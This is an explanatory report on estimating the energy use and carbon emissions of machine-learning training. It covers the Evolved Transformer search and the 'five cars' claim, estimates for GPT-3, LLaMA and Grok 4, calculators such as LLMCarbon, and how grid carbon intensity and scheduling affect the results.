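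The energy use of a later search at Google is easier to estimate because *Primer* (2021), the paper describing it, gives the average test time. The search looked for designs that perform well after 24 hours of training, but testing each of about 25,000 candidates took only 1.1 hours on average, or about 27,500 hours in total. Assuming 24 hours per candidate would overestimate the computing by a factor of 22. At the 208 watts and PUE of the earlier search, the tests would use 6.3 MWh, close to the 6.2 MWh that Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) report in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*.

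In his lecture slides *Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning*, Patterson (2022) advises estimators to check their results with the original researchers before publishing, because there is no good way to correct a faulty number afterward. He also wants developers to publish their own energy and emissions figures. Google has not done so consistently. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists it among ten companies that disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact.

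### From one search to "five cars"

The comparison with cars began in the 2019 paper. A table on its first page lists 126,000 pounds of CO2e for an average car's lifetime, including fuel, and 626,155 pounds for the search, about five times as much. The search appears under the heading "Training one model (GPU)," below the big Transformer, which the paper estimates emitted 192 pounds in one training run.

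*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), whose four authors include Strubell, traces how the estimate spread. One of the 2019 authors posted the table on Twitter, the post was widely shared, and *MIT Technology Review* and *Forbes* reported the number. Readers then took it as typical of AI training.

The wording of the early coverage supports this account. Slashdot's *Training a Single AI Model Can Emit As Much Carbon*, which excerpts the June 2019 *MIT Technology Review* article, attributes the 626,000 pounds to training "several common large AI models" and then names the Transformer, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Strubell and colleagues gave no emissions estimate for GPT-2, and their highest estimate for the other three was 1,438 pounds, for BERT, which is less than a four-hundredth of 626,000.

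Some coverage was more careful. Vice's *Yes, AI Has a Carbon Footprint* compared an ordinary model's emissions with those of a flight across the United States and attributed the five-car figure to a different model, though it still called the search "training." In November 2019, CleanTechnica's *No, Machine Learning Does Not Have A Huge Carbon Debt* argued that the problem was smaller than reported. But the simpler version was still circulating in December 2020, when an article in The Conversation by an AI researcher repeated that, by some estimates, training an AI model generates as much carbon as building and driving five cars.

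Scientific papers made the same mistake. Patterson's slides name one by Thompson and colleagues, which gave the search's two million GPU-hours and cost of millions of dollars as what training the Evolved Transformer required. A second, by Freitag and colleagues, did the same with the five-car emissions figure. *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022) gives the actual figures for one training run as 120 TPU-hours, $40 and 2.4 kg of CO2e, which makes the five-car figure 120,000 times too high for a single training run.

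That ratio depends on the 2.4 kg figure, which assumes a data center in Iowa and subtracts the clean energy that Google bought there. Without the subtraction, the run emitted 14.3 kg, and the five-car figure is about 20,000 times too high. The search used 7.5 MWh, as much energy as 250 training runs at 30 kWh each.

Luccioni and colleagues read 100 news articles that a search for "ChatGPT energy consumption" returned in April 2025, and found that 9% still repeated the claim that training a language model emits as much as five cars. They explain how readers took the number out of context, but don't mention the correction showing that 284 tons was also far too high for the search itself.

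They do point out that large language models now often exceed the "five cars" estimate. Google reported 1,248 tons for training its Gemma models, and Meta reported 11,390 tons for its Llama 3 family, which is 40 times the estimate. The estimate was wrong for the models of 2019 and would be much too low for these later ones.

### Did the search pay for itself?

A search can reduce total emissions if the design it finds saves enough energy in later training. Patterson and colleagues argue that this happened with Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that used the Evolved Transformer. Training Meena emitted 96.4 tons. By their estimate, using a plain Transformer would have emitted 48.5 tons more, so a single reuse of the design saved 15 times the emissions of the search.

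No one measured that saving directly. It is based on the assumption that a plain Transformer would have needed 50% more energy, and the paper does not show where this number comes from. The paper's own measurements on translation are less favorable to the Evolved Transformer. On TPU v2 chips, the plain Transformer used a third more energy than an Evolved Transformer of equal accuracy. On TPU v3 chips, the type used to train Meena, it took 19% longer.

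*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), the paper on Meena, compares the two designs after 738,000 training steps each. The Evolved Transformer had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 10.2, compared with 10.7 for the plain Transformer. A 50% saving is possible, because progress usually slows late in training and the plain model might have needed many more steps to catch up. But Google also trained a large plain Transformer for the project, so the new design did not save the energy used in that run.

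The table tests the claim with each of the three savings. The last column includes the preliminary searches.

| Extra energy or time for a plain Transformer | Emissions saved on Meena | Saving ÷ main search (3.2 t) | Saving ÷ all searches (27–30 t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as the claim assumes | 48.5 t | 15 | 1.6–1.8 |
| 33%, from energy on TPU v2 | 32 t | 10 | 1.1–1.2 |
| 19%, from time on TPU v3 | 18 t | 6 | 0.6–0.7 |

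The savings from Meena probably did offset the main search's emissions, since a saving of about 3% would have been enough. The factor of 15 is at the high end, and Meena alone may not have offset the total if the preliminary searches are included.

Smaller models need many more training runs to save as much energy as the search used. In 2022, Patterson and colleagues wrote that such a search is a net gain if people train the resulting model more than a few times. This is true for a model as large as Meena. On the translation task, however, the Evolved Transformer saved only about 10 kWh per run, so it would take around 750 runs to save the 7.5 MWh used by the main search. Google released the design for anyone to use, but Patterson and colleagues don't say how many models others trained with it.

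The comparison also depends on the alternatives the researchers had. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* describes a method that slightly outperformed the Evolved Transformer in three of four runs. One search with this method cost about $1,250 on eight V100 GPUs, and the evolutionary search needed about 874 times as many training steps. The method came two years later, so it was not an option in 2018. But anyone deciding whether to repeat an evolutionary search should compare that search with the cheaper method as well as with doing no search.

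## GPT-3 and later models: estimates from the amount of computation

Strubell and colleagues used the right number of steps for the Evolved Transformer search but multiplied it by the wrong time per step. People estimating the energy use of large language models often know neither the number of steps nor the hours of training, only the total number of arithmetic operations. To get a running time, they must divide that total by the speed of a chip, which is hard to guess.

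The best-known estimate of this kind is for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI introduced in 2020. OpenAI reported that training it took 3.14 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. A year later, Patterson and colleagues used this figure to estimate the energy use and emissions of the training.

### GPT-3: 1,287 MWh and 552 tons

The calculation has four steps:

- 3.14 × 10^23 operations ÷ (24.6 × 10^12 operations per second × 3,600) = 3.546 million GPU-hours
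- 3.546 million GPU-hours ÷ 10,000 GPUs ÷ 24 = 14.8 days
- 3.546 million GPU-hours × 0.33 kW × a PUE of 1.10 = 1,287 MWh
- 1,287 MWh × 0.429 tons of CO2e per MWh = 552 tons

The second step does not affect the result, since training on 1,000 GPUs for 148 days would take the same number of GPU-hours. Patterson and colleagues included a number of GPUs only to fill in their table, so the 14.8 days is not a measured training time.

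| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 3.14 × 10^23 | OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 |
| Speed of each V100 GPU | 24.6 trillion operations per second | OpenAI, privately |
| Power per GPU | 330 watts | OpenAI, privately |
| PUE | 1.10 | OpenAI, privately |
| Number of GPUs | 10,000 | Suggested by an Nvidia press release |
| Carbon intensity | 0.429 kg per kWh | US average for 2020 |

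An outsider could have checked the first input, the amount of computation. At six operations per parameter per token, 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens require 3.15 × 10^23 operations, within 0.3% of OpenAI's figure. The speed was much harder to guess. GPT-3's training ran at 19.7% of the V100's peak of 125 trillion operations per second. The table shows estimates under other assumptions, with the same power and PUE.

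| Assumed share of peak speed | Days on 10,000 GPUs | Energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.9 | 253 MWh | 109 t |
| 47% | 6.2 | 539 MWh | 231 t |
| 40% | 7.3 | 633 MWh | 272 t |
| 27% | 10.8 | 938 MWh | 402 t |
| 19.7% (OpenAI's figure) | 14.8 | 1,287 MWh | 552 t |

Assuming 40% would have seemed reasonable and would have halved the estimate. *LLMCarbon* (Faiz, Kaneda and colleagues, 2023) cites a test in which about 1,500 V100s reached 47% on a model of GPT-3's size. It attributes OpenAI's lower speed to spreading the work over 10,000 GPUs, but that number comes from the press release, so the cause is uncertain.

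The power was easier to guess. Patterson and colleagues give an average of 325 watts per V100 for GPT-3 and the much smaller Transformer (Big), which implies about 320 watts for the smaller model. Even using the V100's rated power of 300 watts, with nothing added for the host machine, would have made the estimate only 9% too low.

Energy per operation varies among Google's large models, so an estimator can't assume that one project's rate applies to another. The last column gives this rate, which is each model's energy use, including data-center overhead (PUE), divided by its number of operations.

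| Model | Chip | Operations | Share of peak speed | Energy | MWh per 10^21 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | TPU v3 | 4.05 × 10^22 | 37% | 85.7 MWh | 2.1 |
| Meena | TPU v3 | 1.12 × 10^23 | 34% | 232 MWh | 2.1 |
| GShard | TPU v3 | 1.33 × 10^22 | 39% | 24.1 MWh | 1.8 |
| Switch Transformer | TPU v3 | 8.22 × 10^22 | 28% | 179 MWh | 2.2 |
| GPT-3 | V100 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 20% | 1,287 MWh | 4.1 |

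The four Google models have similar rates, but applying their rate to GPT-3 would have underestimated its energy use by about half. The chips used to train the Google models and GPT-3 have almost the same peak speed, so comparing specifications alone would not have shown the difference.

GShard and Switch Transformer are sparse models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Switch Transformer has 1.5 trillion parameters, but Faiz and colleagues calculate its number of operations from a base model of 7.41 billion. Using all 1.5 trillion would overestimate the number of operations about 200-fold. An outsider therefore can't calculate a sparse model's operations from its total size alone.

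### Meta's shortcut: hours at rated power

A developer that publishes GPU-hours removes the problem of speed. Meta has done this for its Llama models, starting with *LLaMA* in 2023, and estimates energy with a simple formula:

energy = GPU-hours × rated GPU power × PUE

For the largest of the first models, with 65 billion parameters, this gives about 450 MWh (1,022,362 hours × 0.4 kW × 1.1). Meta multiplied the energy by a US average of 0.385 kg per kWh to get 173 tons.

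Like other static estimates, the formula usually overstates the GPU's own power and leaves out the rest of the server. In ordinary pretraining on recent GPUs, the omission appears to be the larger error, so the result is too low:

- For BLOOM, Meta's formula gives 475 MWh. The power measured at the supercomputer, 200 kW, implies 564 MWh for the run, so the formula is about 16% too low.
- Eight H100s have a combined rating of 5.6 kW. The H100 servers that Newkirk and colleagues analyzed averaged 7.7 to 7.8 kW during long language-model runs, which puts the formula about 27% too low.

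The formula instead overestimates energy use when GPUs spend most of their time waiting. Some of the training GPUs in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning averaged 129 watts. The formula would be far too high for that stage because it uses the H100's rated power of 700 watts, about three times what an idle server draws per GPU.

The GPU-hours listed for the largest model in the emissions table may leave out time lost to crashes and restarts. *LLaMA* gives a training speed of 380 tokens per second per GPU for this model. At that speed, training on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 1.02 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the total in the table.

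Those figures also imply that LLaMA's training ran at about 149 trillion operations per second on each A100, or 48% of the chip's peak of 312 trillion. GPT-3's training reached 20% of peak on the previous generation of chips. By Meta's formula, training LLaMA used 0.8 MWh per 10^21 operations, a fifth of GPT-3's rate, although measuring the whole server's energy use would probably narrow the gap.

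Meta also estimated that developing all four LLaMA models took 2,638 MWh, based on 2,048 GPUs running for "approximately 5 months." With the paper's own figures for power and PUE, that total matches only four months of use. Five months would give about 3,290 MWh.

The estimates for Llama 4 in 2025 still used the same method. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a catalog page that reproduces Meta's model card, lists 5.0 million H100-hours for one model and 2.38 million for another, at 700 watts. Their emissions are 1,354 and 645 tons, respectively. At the rated power, the two models together used 5,170 MWh before accounting for PUE. If each of their servers drew the 7.7 kW that Newkirk and colleagues found, the figure would be 7,100 MWh.

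The card also lists "market-based" emissions of zero for both models. Meta explains that it matches all its electricity use with clean and renewable energy, according to a passage from the card quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company documents. This accounting method makes the market-based figure zero but doesn't change how much electricity the machines used.

### Online calculators on large models

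General-purpose calculators also need the running time. In April 2021, Patterson and colleagues compared estimates from two calculators with their own emissions figures for the models above and for smaller translation models, choosing the region closest to each data center. ML CO2 Impact, from Lacoste and colleagues, gave 0.53 to 1.64 times the paper's figures, and Green Algorithms gave 0.91 to 2.42 times.

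The averages were more accurate than the individual estimates. ML CO2 Impact's geometric mean was 0.92 because its overestimates and underestimates nearly canceled. Green Algorithms' was 1.48. A calculator can therefore give a reasonable total for a large group of models even if it is wrong by almost a factor of two for one of them.

Results from Green Algorithms also depended on when and how someone used it. The paper introducing the tool put Meena's emissions at 164 tons. When Patterson and colleagues used the online version, it gave 85 tons for a Google data center in Virginia, compared with their own figure of 96 tons.

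Rated power is closer to actual power use for some chips than for others. The V100 can adjust its speed and voltage to run close to its power limit. Google's TPU v3 couldn't, and the chips training the four large models drew between 245 and 310 watts each, including the host's share, compared with a rating of 450. An estimate based on rated power would be 45% to 84% too high for those models and 9% too low for GPT-3.

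### LLMCarbon: errors of up to 8%, with most of the answers supplied

Faiz and colleagues designed LLMCarbon to predict a language model's emissions before the model is trained. It calculates the number of operations from the numbers of parameters and tokens, predicts the chips' speed from how they divide the work, and estimates the energy used. In a test on five models, the predictions were within 8.2% of the published emissions.

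The table adds a column to their results for the error from the operation count alone, with the count calculated as six operations per parameter per token. For the two sparse models, this calculation uses the size of the base model. XLM is a multilingual model from Meta.

| Model | Published emissions | LLMCarbon | LLMCarbon's error | Error in the operation count alone | ML CO2 Impact, as reported by Faiz and colleagues |
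|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 46.7 t | 45.66 t | −2.2% | −18.5% | 89.4 t |
| GPT-3 | 552.1 t | 553.87 t | +0.3% | +0.3% | 955.2 t |
| GShard | 4.3 t | 4.46 t | +3.8% | +3.8% | 8.4 t |
| Switch Transformer | 59.1 t | 63.9 t | +8.2% | +8.2% | 137.3 t |
| XLM | 39 t | 37.6 t | −3.5% | −3.3% | 67.0 t |

For four of the models, the error in the operation count explains essentially the whole difference, so the other inputs must have been almost identical to those behind the published emissions. The paper's table lists these inputs: achieved speed, average system power, PUE, carbon intensity, number of chips and training days. Faiz and colleagues took the values for four models from Patterson and colleagues, and those for XLM from a paper by Meta researchers. The table also includes outputs, without marking which values are inputs and which are outputs.

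The test therefore shows that six operations per parameter per token is a good approximation. It doesn't show that LLMCarbon can predict a chip's speed or power, which caused the large errors in the GPT-3 example. The software's general energy formula multiplies a component's peak power by the fraction of its peak speed that it reaches. For GPT-3 this gives 300 watts × 19.7%, or 59 watts per GPU, yet the published prediction fits the measured 330 watts.

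T5 is the exception, but its good result may depend on an inconsistency in the number of training tokens. The table lists 500 billion, which would give 38 tons, 18.5% too low. The published figure of 45.66 tons corresponds exactly to 600 billion tokens.

The last column is also doubtful. Faiz and colleagues report that ML CO2 Impact overestimated emissions by 69% to 132%, and blame the tool's assumption that chips always run at peak speed and power. But a higher assumed speed would shorten the training and lower the estimate. And with the listed hours, PUE and carbon intensity, V100s at their rated power would give about 502 tons for GPT-3, well short of 955 tons. The comparison makes LLMCarbon look better than it would against a careful static estimate.

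LLMCarbon also estimates embodied emissions. Its total for XLM's hardware was 3% below the published figure, but some of the estimates behind that total are questionable. LLMCarbon assigns a V100 less than 10 kg of CO2e, based on the area of the main chip, while the studies in the BLOOM section estimate more than 120 kg for a whole A100 card. Solid-state drives make up almost two-thirds of LLMCarbon's total.

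### One assumed speed for 103 models

*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* applied one method to the models in Epoch AI's database of notable AI systems. Only 131 of the 897 models had both a training duration and a number of chips listed. For another 103, the study estimated the total chip time by dividing the number of training operations by 27% of the chip's peak speed.

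To get the 27%, the study compared the two estimates of GPU-hours for 119 models with both kinds of information, excluded 19 whose implied speed was above the peak or below a tenth of it, and fitted a line to the rest. The line accounts for 98% of the variation, but on a logarithmic scale and across models that differ enormously in size, so the errors for single models can still be substantial. For GPT-3, assuming 27% makes the energy estimate 27% too low.

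Excluding the slowest models also means the method won't identify a model that really did run slowly. Two of the three weather models described earlier would have fallen outside the accepted range.

The study also tested speeds of 20% and 35%. For an affected model, the slower speed raises GPU-hours by 35% and the faster one lowers them by 23%. The published averages across all 234 models are smaller, at +10% and −17%, because most of the models had reported durations. The sizes of these two averages seem to be swapped, since the slower speed should cause the larger change.

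The study's estimate for BLOOM shows that an accurate count of computing hours can still lead to an inaccurate emissions estimate. It gives 220 tons, compared with published totals of 50 to 80. The method assigns each model the electricity mix of its developers' country, using the first country listed when there are several, and it didn't assign BLOOM the French mix. *LLaMA* had estimated 183 tons for BLOOM's electricity by deliberately assuming a US average, so the estimate of computing hours can't explain the gap.

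For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the study starts from 57 million A100-hours:

| | Energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 27.4 GWh | 10,200 t |
| Cooling and other infrastructure | 5.4 GWh | 2,000 t |
| Hardware manufacturing | Not counted | 3,300 t |
| Total | 32.8 GWh | About 15,000 t |

The study checks this total against a Medium article that estimated GPT-4's emissions at 12,000 to 15,000 tons. The article's estimate also comes from outside OpenAI and excludes manufacturing, so the study's comparable figure is about 12,200 tons. OpenAI has confirmed neither estimate. If both started from the same unconfirmed GPU-hours, their agreement is weak evidence of the true emissions.

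A third estimate for GPT-4 is 5,184 tons, less than half the comparable estimate of 12,200 tons. It comes from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as reported in Outlook Business' *Training Latest AI Models Emits 250x More Carbon Than an Average American*. The same list gave 588 tons for GPT-3, 7% above the estimate based on OpenAI's own measurements.

### Grok 4: 73,000 or 154,000 tons

Developers of the largest models now publish less than OpenAI did for GPT-3. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations of several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders need the parameter count and dataset size to calculate the number of operations in training, and the training duration to calculate GPU-hours.

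Epoch AI estimates missing computation figures in three ways, according to Stanford HAI. It calculates them from the hardware used and how long it ran, or counts operations from the model's design and training data. If neither is possible, it compares the model's test scores with those of models whose computation is known. The last method is the weakest, because better data can raise scores without more computation. Stanford HAI reports that a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several tests, although it is nearly 90 times smaller.

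Two published estimates of the emissions from training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, differ by a factor of 2.1. Epoch AI estimates that training used 310 GWh and emitted about 154,000 tons, and it shows each step of its calculation. Stanford HAI estimates 72,816 tons. It probably got this figure by applying Meta's shortcut and Meta's 2023 carbon intensity to Epoch AI's GPU-hours, since that calculation gives a result within 0.2% of Stanford's.

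| | Epoch AI | Meta's shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| H100-hours | 246 million | 246 million |
| Average power per GPU | 525 W (75% of 700 W) | 700 W |
| Multiplier for other hardware | 2.03 | None |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Energy | 315 GWh | 189 GWh |
| Carbon intensity | 0.49 kg/kWh (natural gas) | 0.385 kg/kWh (US average) |
| Emissions | 154,000 t | 72,900 t |

Epoch AI's power figure is more realistic than the shortcut's. It is 1,066 watts per GPU before PUE, about 10% above the 960 to 975 watts that Newkirk and colleagues measured in H100 servers. Storage and extra network equipment could explain the difference. The shortcut's 700 watts is 27% below those measurements. Epoch AI's method would give 270 GWh with the Olmo 3 audit's factor of 1.74 instead of 2.03.

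A larger uncertainty in both estimates comes from the figure of 246 million hours, which is based on what xAI disclosed about the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how much more training Grok 4 received. Epoch AI says xAI's statements are often vague and warns of significant uncertainty, but gives no range for the hours or the energy.

Epoch AI's operation count allows a rough check of this estimate. *Power & grid demand*, a website that republishes Epoch AI's data, lists 10^26.7, or about 5 × 10^26, operations for Grok 4. To complete them in 246 million GPU-hours, each GPU would have to average 566 trillion operations per second. That is 57% of the H100's peak of 989 trillion for 16-bit arithmetic, a higher share than any of the large language models above achieved. Training would need about 400 GWh at the 45% that Wang and colleagues assume for H100s, and about 600 GWh at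 30%. The lower estimate based on 246 million GPU-hours remains plausible if xAI did some of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak speed.

The comparison used to illustrate an energy total can also mislead. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) compares Grok 4's training, at 310 GWh, with a year's energy for a town of 4,000 Americans. The town's figure includes its share of all the energy used in the US economy, including fuel for cars and factories. The same guide puts household electricity use at 29 kWh a day, so 310 GWh would supply about 29,000 homes for a year.

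The website lists 10^26.6 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 10^25.8 for GPT-5. At Grok 4's ratio of energy to operations, the two models would have used about 250 and 40 GWh. These energy figures are very rough, because the ratio for GPT-3 was more than six times as high and OpenAI's hardware may differ from xAI's. A newer model doesn't necessarily take more operations. If the listed counts are right, an estimator who extended the trend from GPT-4.5 would have overestimated GPT-5's operations at least sixfold.

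Forecasts also vary widely. Epoch AI, working with the electricity research organization EPRI, expects the largest training runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Converting that power to energy would also require a guess at how long each run will last.

### Why reinforcement learning weakens the count

GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token in a fixed collection of text. It processed every token in the same way, so the number of tokens determined the amount of computation, and one average computing speed could describe the whole run. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates the answers it is trained on, and generating answers uses the hardware very differently from training on them.

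Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes about six. But a model generates its answer one token at a time, so the GPU spends much of its time moving parameters in and out of memory. Faiz and colleagues calculated that 16 A100s generating answers with GPT-3 run at 9.26% of their peak speed. Denain and Wu likewise assumed lower speeds for reinforcement learning than for most other training.

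Suppose a model writes at 5% of the peak and trains at 35%, and it trains once on every token it writes. Writing accounts for a quarter of the operations but 70% of the GPU time:

| | Operations per parameter per token | Share of peak speed | Relative GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2 | 5% | 40 |
| Training | 6 | 35% | 17 |
| Total | 8 | 14% on average | 57 |

Applying 35% to all eight operations would give a relative time of 23, which is too low by a factor of 2.5. Time was divided similarly in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, where the GPUs generating answers accounted for 64% of the hours.

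The GPUs that do the training may also spend most of their time waiting for answers, as they did for Olmo 3. Waiting GPUs perform no operations but still use electricity, so even an exact count of operations would miss part of the energy.

Outsiders also don't know how many tokens the model generated during training. A developer may generate many answers to each question and discard those that aren't useful for training. Generating the discarded answers uses energy, but they never become training data. Answers to harder questions tend to be longer, and their length can change as the model learns, so the number of questions isn't enough to calculate the total either.

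### The energy behind synthetic data

Synthetic data causes a different error, because a correct count for the final run can still leave out a large part of the work. Training on a token takes the same arithmetic whether a person or another model wrote it, but the operations a model used to write it belong to an earlier job, possibly on other machines.

Generating synthetic text can take more operations than training on it. If the model that generates the text has ten times as many parameters as the model trained on it, each token takes 20 operations per parameter of the smaller model to generate and six to train on. Generating text that the developer later filters out adds more operations, and the slow speed of generation raises the energy use further. For Olmo 3, producing the synthetic data used slightly more energy than all the final runs combined.

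Synthetic data can reduce the training computation that outsiders can see. Stanford HAI cites research in which mixing real and synthetic text sped up training by a factor of five to ten. An estimate based only on the shorter run would overstate the saving because it would leave out the computation used to generate the synthetic text.

A developer can use the same synthetic text to train several models, so assigning all the energy used to generate it to one model may be unfair. The Olmo 3 audit instead reported synthetic data on its own line. For a closed model, an outsider usually doesn't know how much of the training text was synthetic, which model wrote it or how often the developer reused it.

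## The same training jobs on different electricity grids

Two people can agree on how much energy a training job used and still publish very different emissions estimates, because each must choose a carbon intensity for the electricity. *LLaMA* gives the example of BLOOM and OPT, an earlier Meta language model of about the same size. It estimates both models' energy with Meta's shortcut, then multiplies by two carbon intensities.

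| | Energy | Emissions on the model's own grid | Emissions at the US average, 0.385 kg/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 475 MWh | 27 t (France, 0.057 kg/kWh) | 183 t |
| OPT | 356 MWh | 82 t (0.231 kg/kWh) | 137 t |

Training OPT emitted three times as much CO2 as training BLOOM, with each model trained on its own grid. If both grids had the same carbon intensity, BLOOM's emissions would be a third higher than OPT's, because it used a third more energy. Using a common carbon intensity removes the effect of location, so the second comparison reflects only the difference in energy use.

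### Eleven training jobs in 16 cloud regions

The best-known study of location is *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues, 2022). It recorded the GPU energy use of 11 training jobs and calculated what each would have emitted in 16 Microsoft Azure regions (nine in North America, six in Europe and one in Australia). WattTime, an organization that estimates emissions from power grids, supplied carbon intensities for every five minutes of 2020. The researchers combined these with energy readings taken at the same interval, so they didn't have to run each job 16 times.

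The smallest jobs trained image classifiers called DenseNets for less than half an hour and used 0.02 to 0.04 kWh. The largest trained a language model with 6.1 billion parameters on 256 A100s for eight days and used 13.8 MWh.

Training a small version of BERT took 37.3 kWh. It would have emitted about 7 kg of CO2 in the cleanest region and 26 kg in the most carbon-intensive one. Averaged over all the jobs, emissions were 200 grams per kWh in the cleanest region and 755 grams in the most carbon-intensive. The large language model had completed only 13% of its training, and Dodge and colleagues estimated that a full run would use 103.5 MWh and emit 21 to 78 tons of CO2, depending on the region. The differences between regions were fairly stable from month to month.

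The energy figures are too low because they cover only the GPUs. In a separate test, the GPU accounted for 74% of the combined power of the GPU, CPUs and memory. The undercount hardly affects the comparison between regions, since every calculation uses the same energy figure. Actually moving a job to another region could also change the PUE, however.

These results describe the grids of 2020, and newer measurements of training jobs are scarce. *On the Effectiveness of the 'Follow-the-Sun' Strategy in Mitigating the Carbon Footprint* (2025) found only one earlier paper, by Dodge and colleagues, that monitored emissions from AI training run in the cloud. Carbon intensities have changed since then. The study of the Lucie model used 21.7 grams per kWh for French electricity. At that intensity, the 475 MWh used for BLOOM would produce 10 tons instead of 27.

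Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, estimated the electricity sources of 403 very large US data centers that operated between May 2024 and April 2025. The carbon intensity of their electricity was about 560 grams per kWh, 52% above the national average of 369 grams. If the same is true of the data centers where developers train models, emissions estimates that use the US average are about a third too low.

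### Waiting for cleaner electricity

Dodge and colleagues also tested whether running a job at a different time could reduce its emissions. In the Central US region, starting a six-hour BERT fine-tuning job at midnight instead of 6:00 raised its emissions by up to 8%. They then simulated two strategies for all 11 jobs. Flexible Start delays a job until the best starting time within a set period and then runs it without interruption. Pause and Resume stops a job whenever carbon intensity is high and continues it when the intensity falls.

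The table gives the average reduction in emissions over all 16 regions and the whole year.

| Job | Normal duration | Flexible Start, up to 24 hours later | Pause and Resume, up to 24 extra hours | Pause and Resume, up to twice the duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet 201 | 0.4 hours | 25.9% | 27.1% | 3.1% |
| BERT fine-tuning | 6 hours | 14.5% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| BERT training | 36 hours | 3.4% | 8.5% | 11.0% |
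| Language model, 6.1 billion parameters | 8 days | 0.5% | 2.5% | 11.4% |
| Largest image classifier | 9 days | 0.5% | 2.4% | 11.3% |

Delaying the start reduces emissions more for short jobs, because a short job can fit into the cleanest part of the day, while a week-long job runs through every part of the day whenever it starts. In some regions, the savings were far above average. In West US, where carbon intensity varies a lot within a day, starting later cut a short job's emissions by up to 80%.

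The largest percentage reductions are for the jobs that emit the least CO2. A 27% reduction saves 2 to 8 grams of CO2 for the DenseNet, while a 2.5% reduction saves 70 to 260 kg for the language model. These ranges span the regions with the lowest and highest carbon intensity, 200 and 755 grams per kWh.

*Carbon-Aware Temporal Data Transfer Scheduling Across Cloud Datacenters* (2025) describes machine-learning training as well suited to being shifted in time, because it can often wait and tolerate interruptions. The table supports this for long runs only if they are allowed to take much longer than usual. Even then, the average saving of 11% is small compared with the nearly fourfold difference between regions. A hyperparameter search made up of many short trials is easier to pause than a single long run, because it can stop between trials without losing work.

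The savings are also upper limits. The simulation scheduled jobs using historical emissions data, whereas a real scheduler would need forecasts, and WattTime's covered only 24 hours. The simulation also left out the time and energy needed to pause and restart. When the language model job's duration was doubled, it paused about once every four hours, and a real job would have to save and reload its model each time.

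Power used by idle machines could cancel the saving. Newkirk and colleagues measured that an idle H100 server uses about 23% of the power it draws in long language-model runs. If the language model's servers behaved similarly and stayed reserved during eight extra days of pauses, their idle consumption would turn the 11% saving into an increase of about 12%. The strategy works if other customers use the machines during the pauses or the operator switches them off.

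### Average and marginal carbon intensity

WattTime's data give marginal carbon intensity, the emissions caused by one additional kilowatt-hour of demand. Most estimates in earlier sections use average intensity, a grid's total emissions divided by its total electricity.

Suppose a grid gets half its electricity from hydroelectric dams and half from gas plants that emit 500 grams of CO2 per kWh (an invented example that ignores the dams' own emissions). The grid's average intensity is 250 grams per kWh. The dams already run as much as their water allows, so when a training job starts, the gas plants burn more fuel and the marginal intensity is 500 grams per kWh. Multiplying by the average gives 25 kg of CO2 for a job that uses 100 kWh, but canceling the job would prevent 50 kg.

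Dodge and colleagues chose marginal intensity to help people decide where and when to run a job. Average intensity can mislead them. A region with plenty of hydroelectric power has a low average, but a gas plant may supply the extra electricity for a job moved there.

However, marginal intensity doesn't work for dividing a grid's emissions among its customers. If every customer in the example calculated their emissions using the 500-gram figure, the total would be twice what the power plants emitted. Marginal intensity is also harder to determine. No meter shows which plant responded to a particular job, so organizations such as WattTime estimate it.

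The answer also depends on the period considered. Over the next few hours, extra demand changes how much existing plants generate (the operating margin). Over several years, steady demand from data centers can lead companies to build new plants (the build margin), which may be cleaner or dirtier than the existing ones. Slides from the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, which writes the most widely used rules for corporate emissions reports, list how to weight these two margins and when to use marginal factors at all as open questions.

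### Which place, which period and which emissions

An average factor also depends on the boundary of the grid. For US states, CodeCarbon uses rates from the Environmental Protection Agency that range from 24 grams per kWh in Vermont to 893 in West Virginia, with a national value of 350. The state rates describe the power plants inside each state, but electricity crosses state lines. The same agency's rate for New England is 246 grams, so the estimate for a job in Vermont is about ten times as high with the regional rate as with the state rate. The regional rate is the better choice for a computer that draws on the shared New England grid.

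The table applies several of these factors to the 475 MWh for BLOOM.

| Carbon factor | Grams per kWh | Emissions for 475 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 24 | 11 t |
| France, as used for BLOOM | 57 | 27 t |
| New England | 246 | 117 t |
| US average in CodeCarbon | 350 | 166 t |
| US average in *LLaMA* | 385 | 183 t |
| World average in CodeCarbon | 475 | 226 t |
| Large US data centers, from Guidi and colleagues | About 560 | 266 t |
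| West Virginia | 893 | 424 t |

The choice between an annual and an hourly factor depends mainly on how long the job runs. Changing the start time of a run that lasts weeks has only a small effect, which suggests that an annual average is usually adequate. For a trial of an hour or two, hourly data can change the result considerably, especially on a grid with a lot of solar power.

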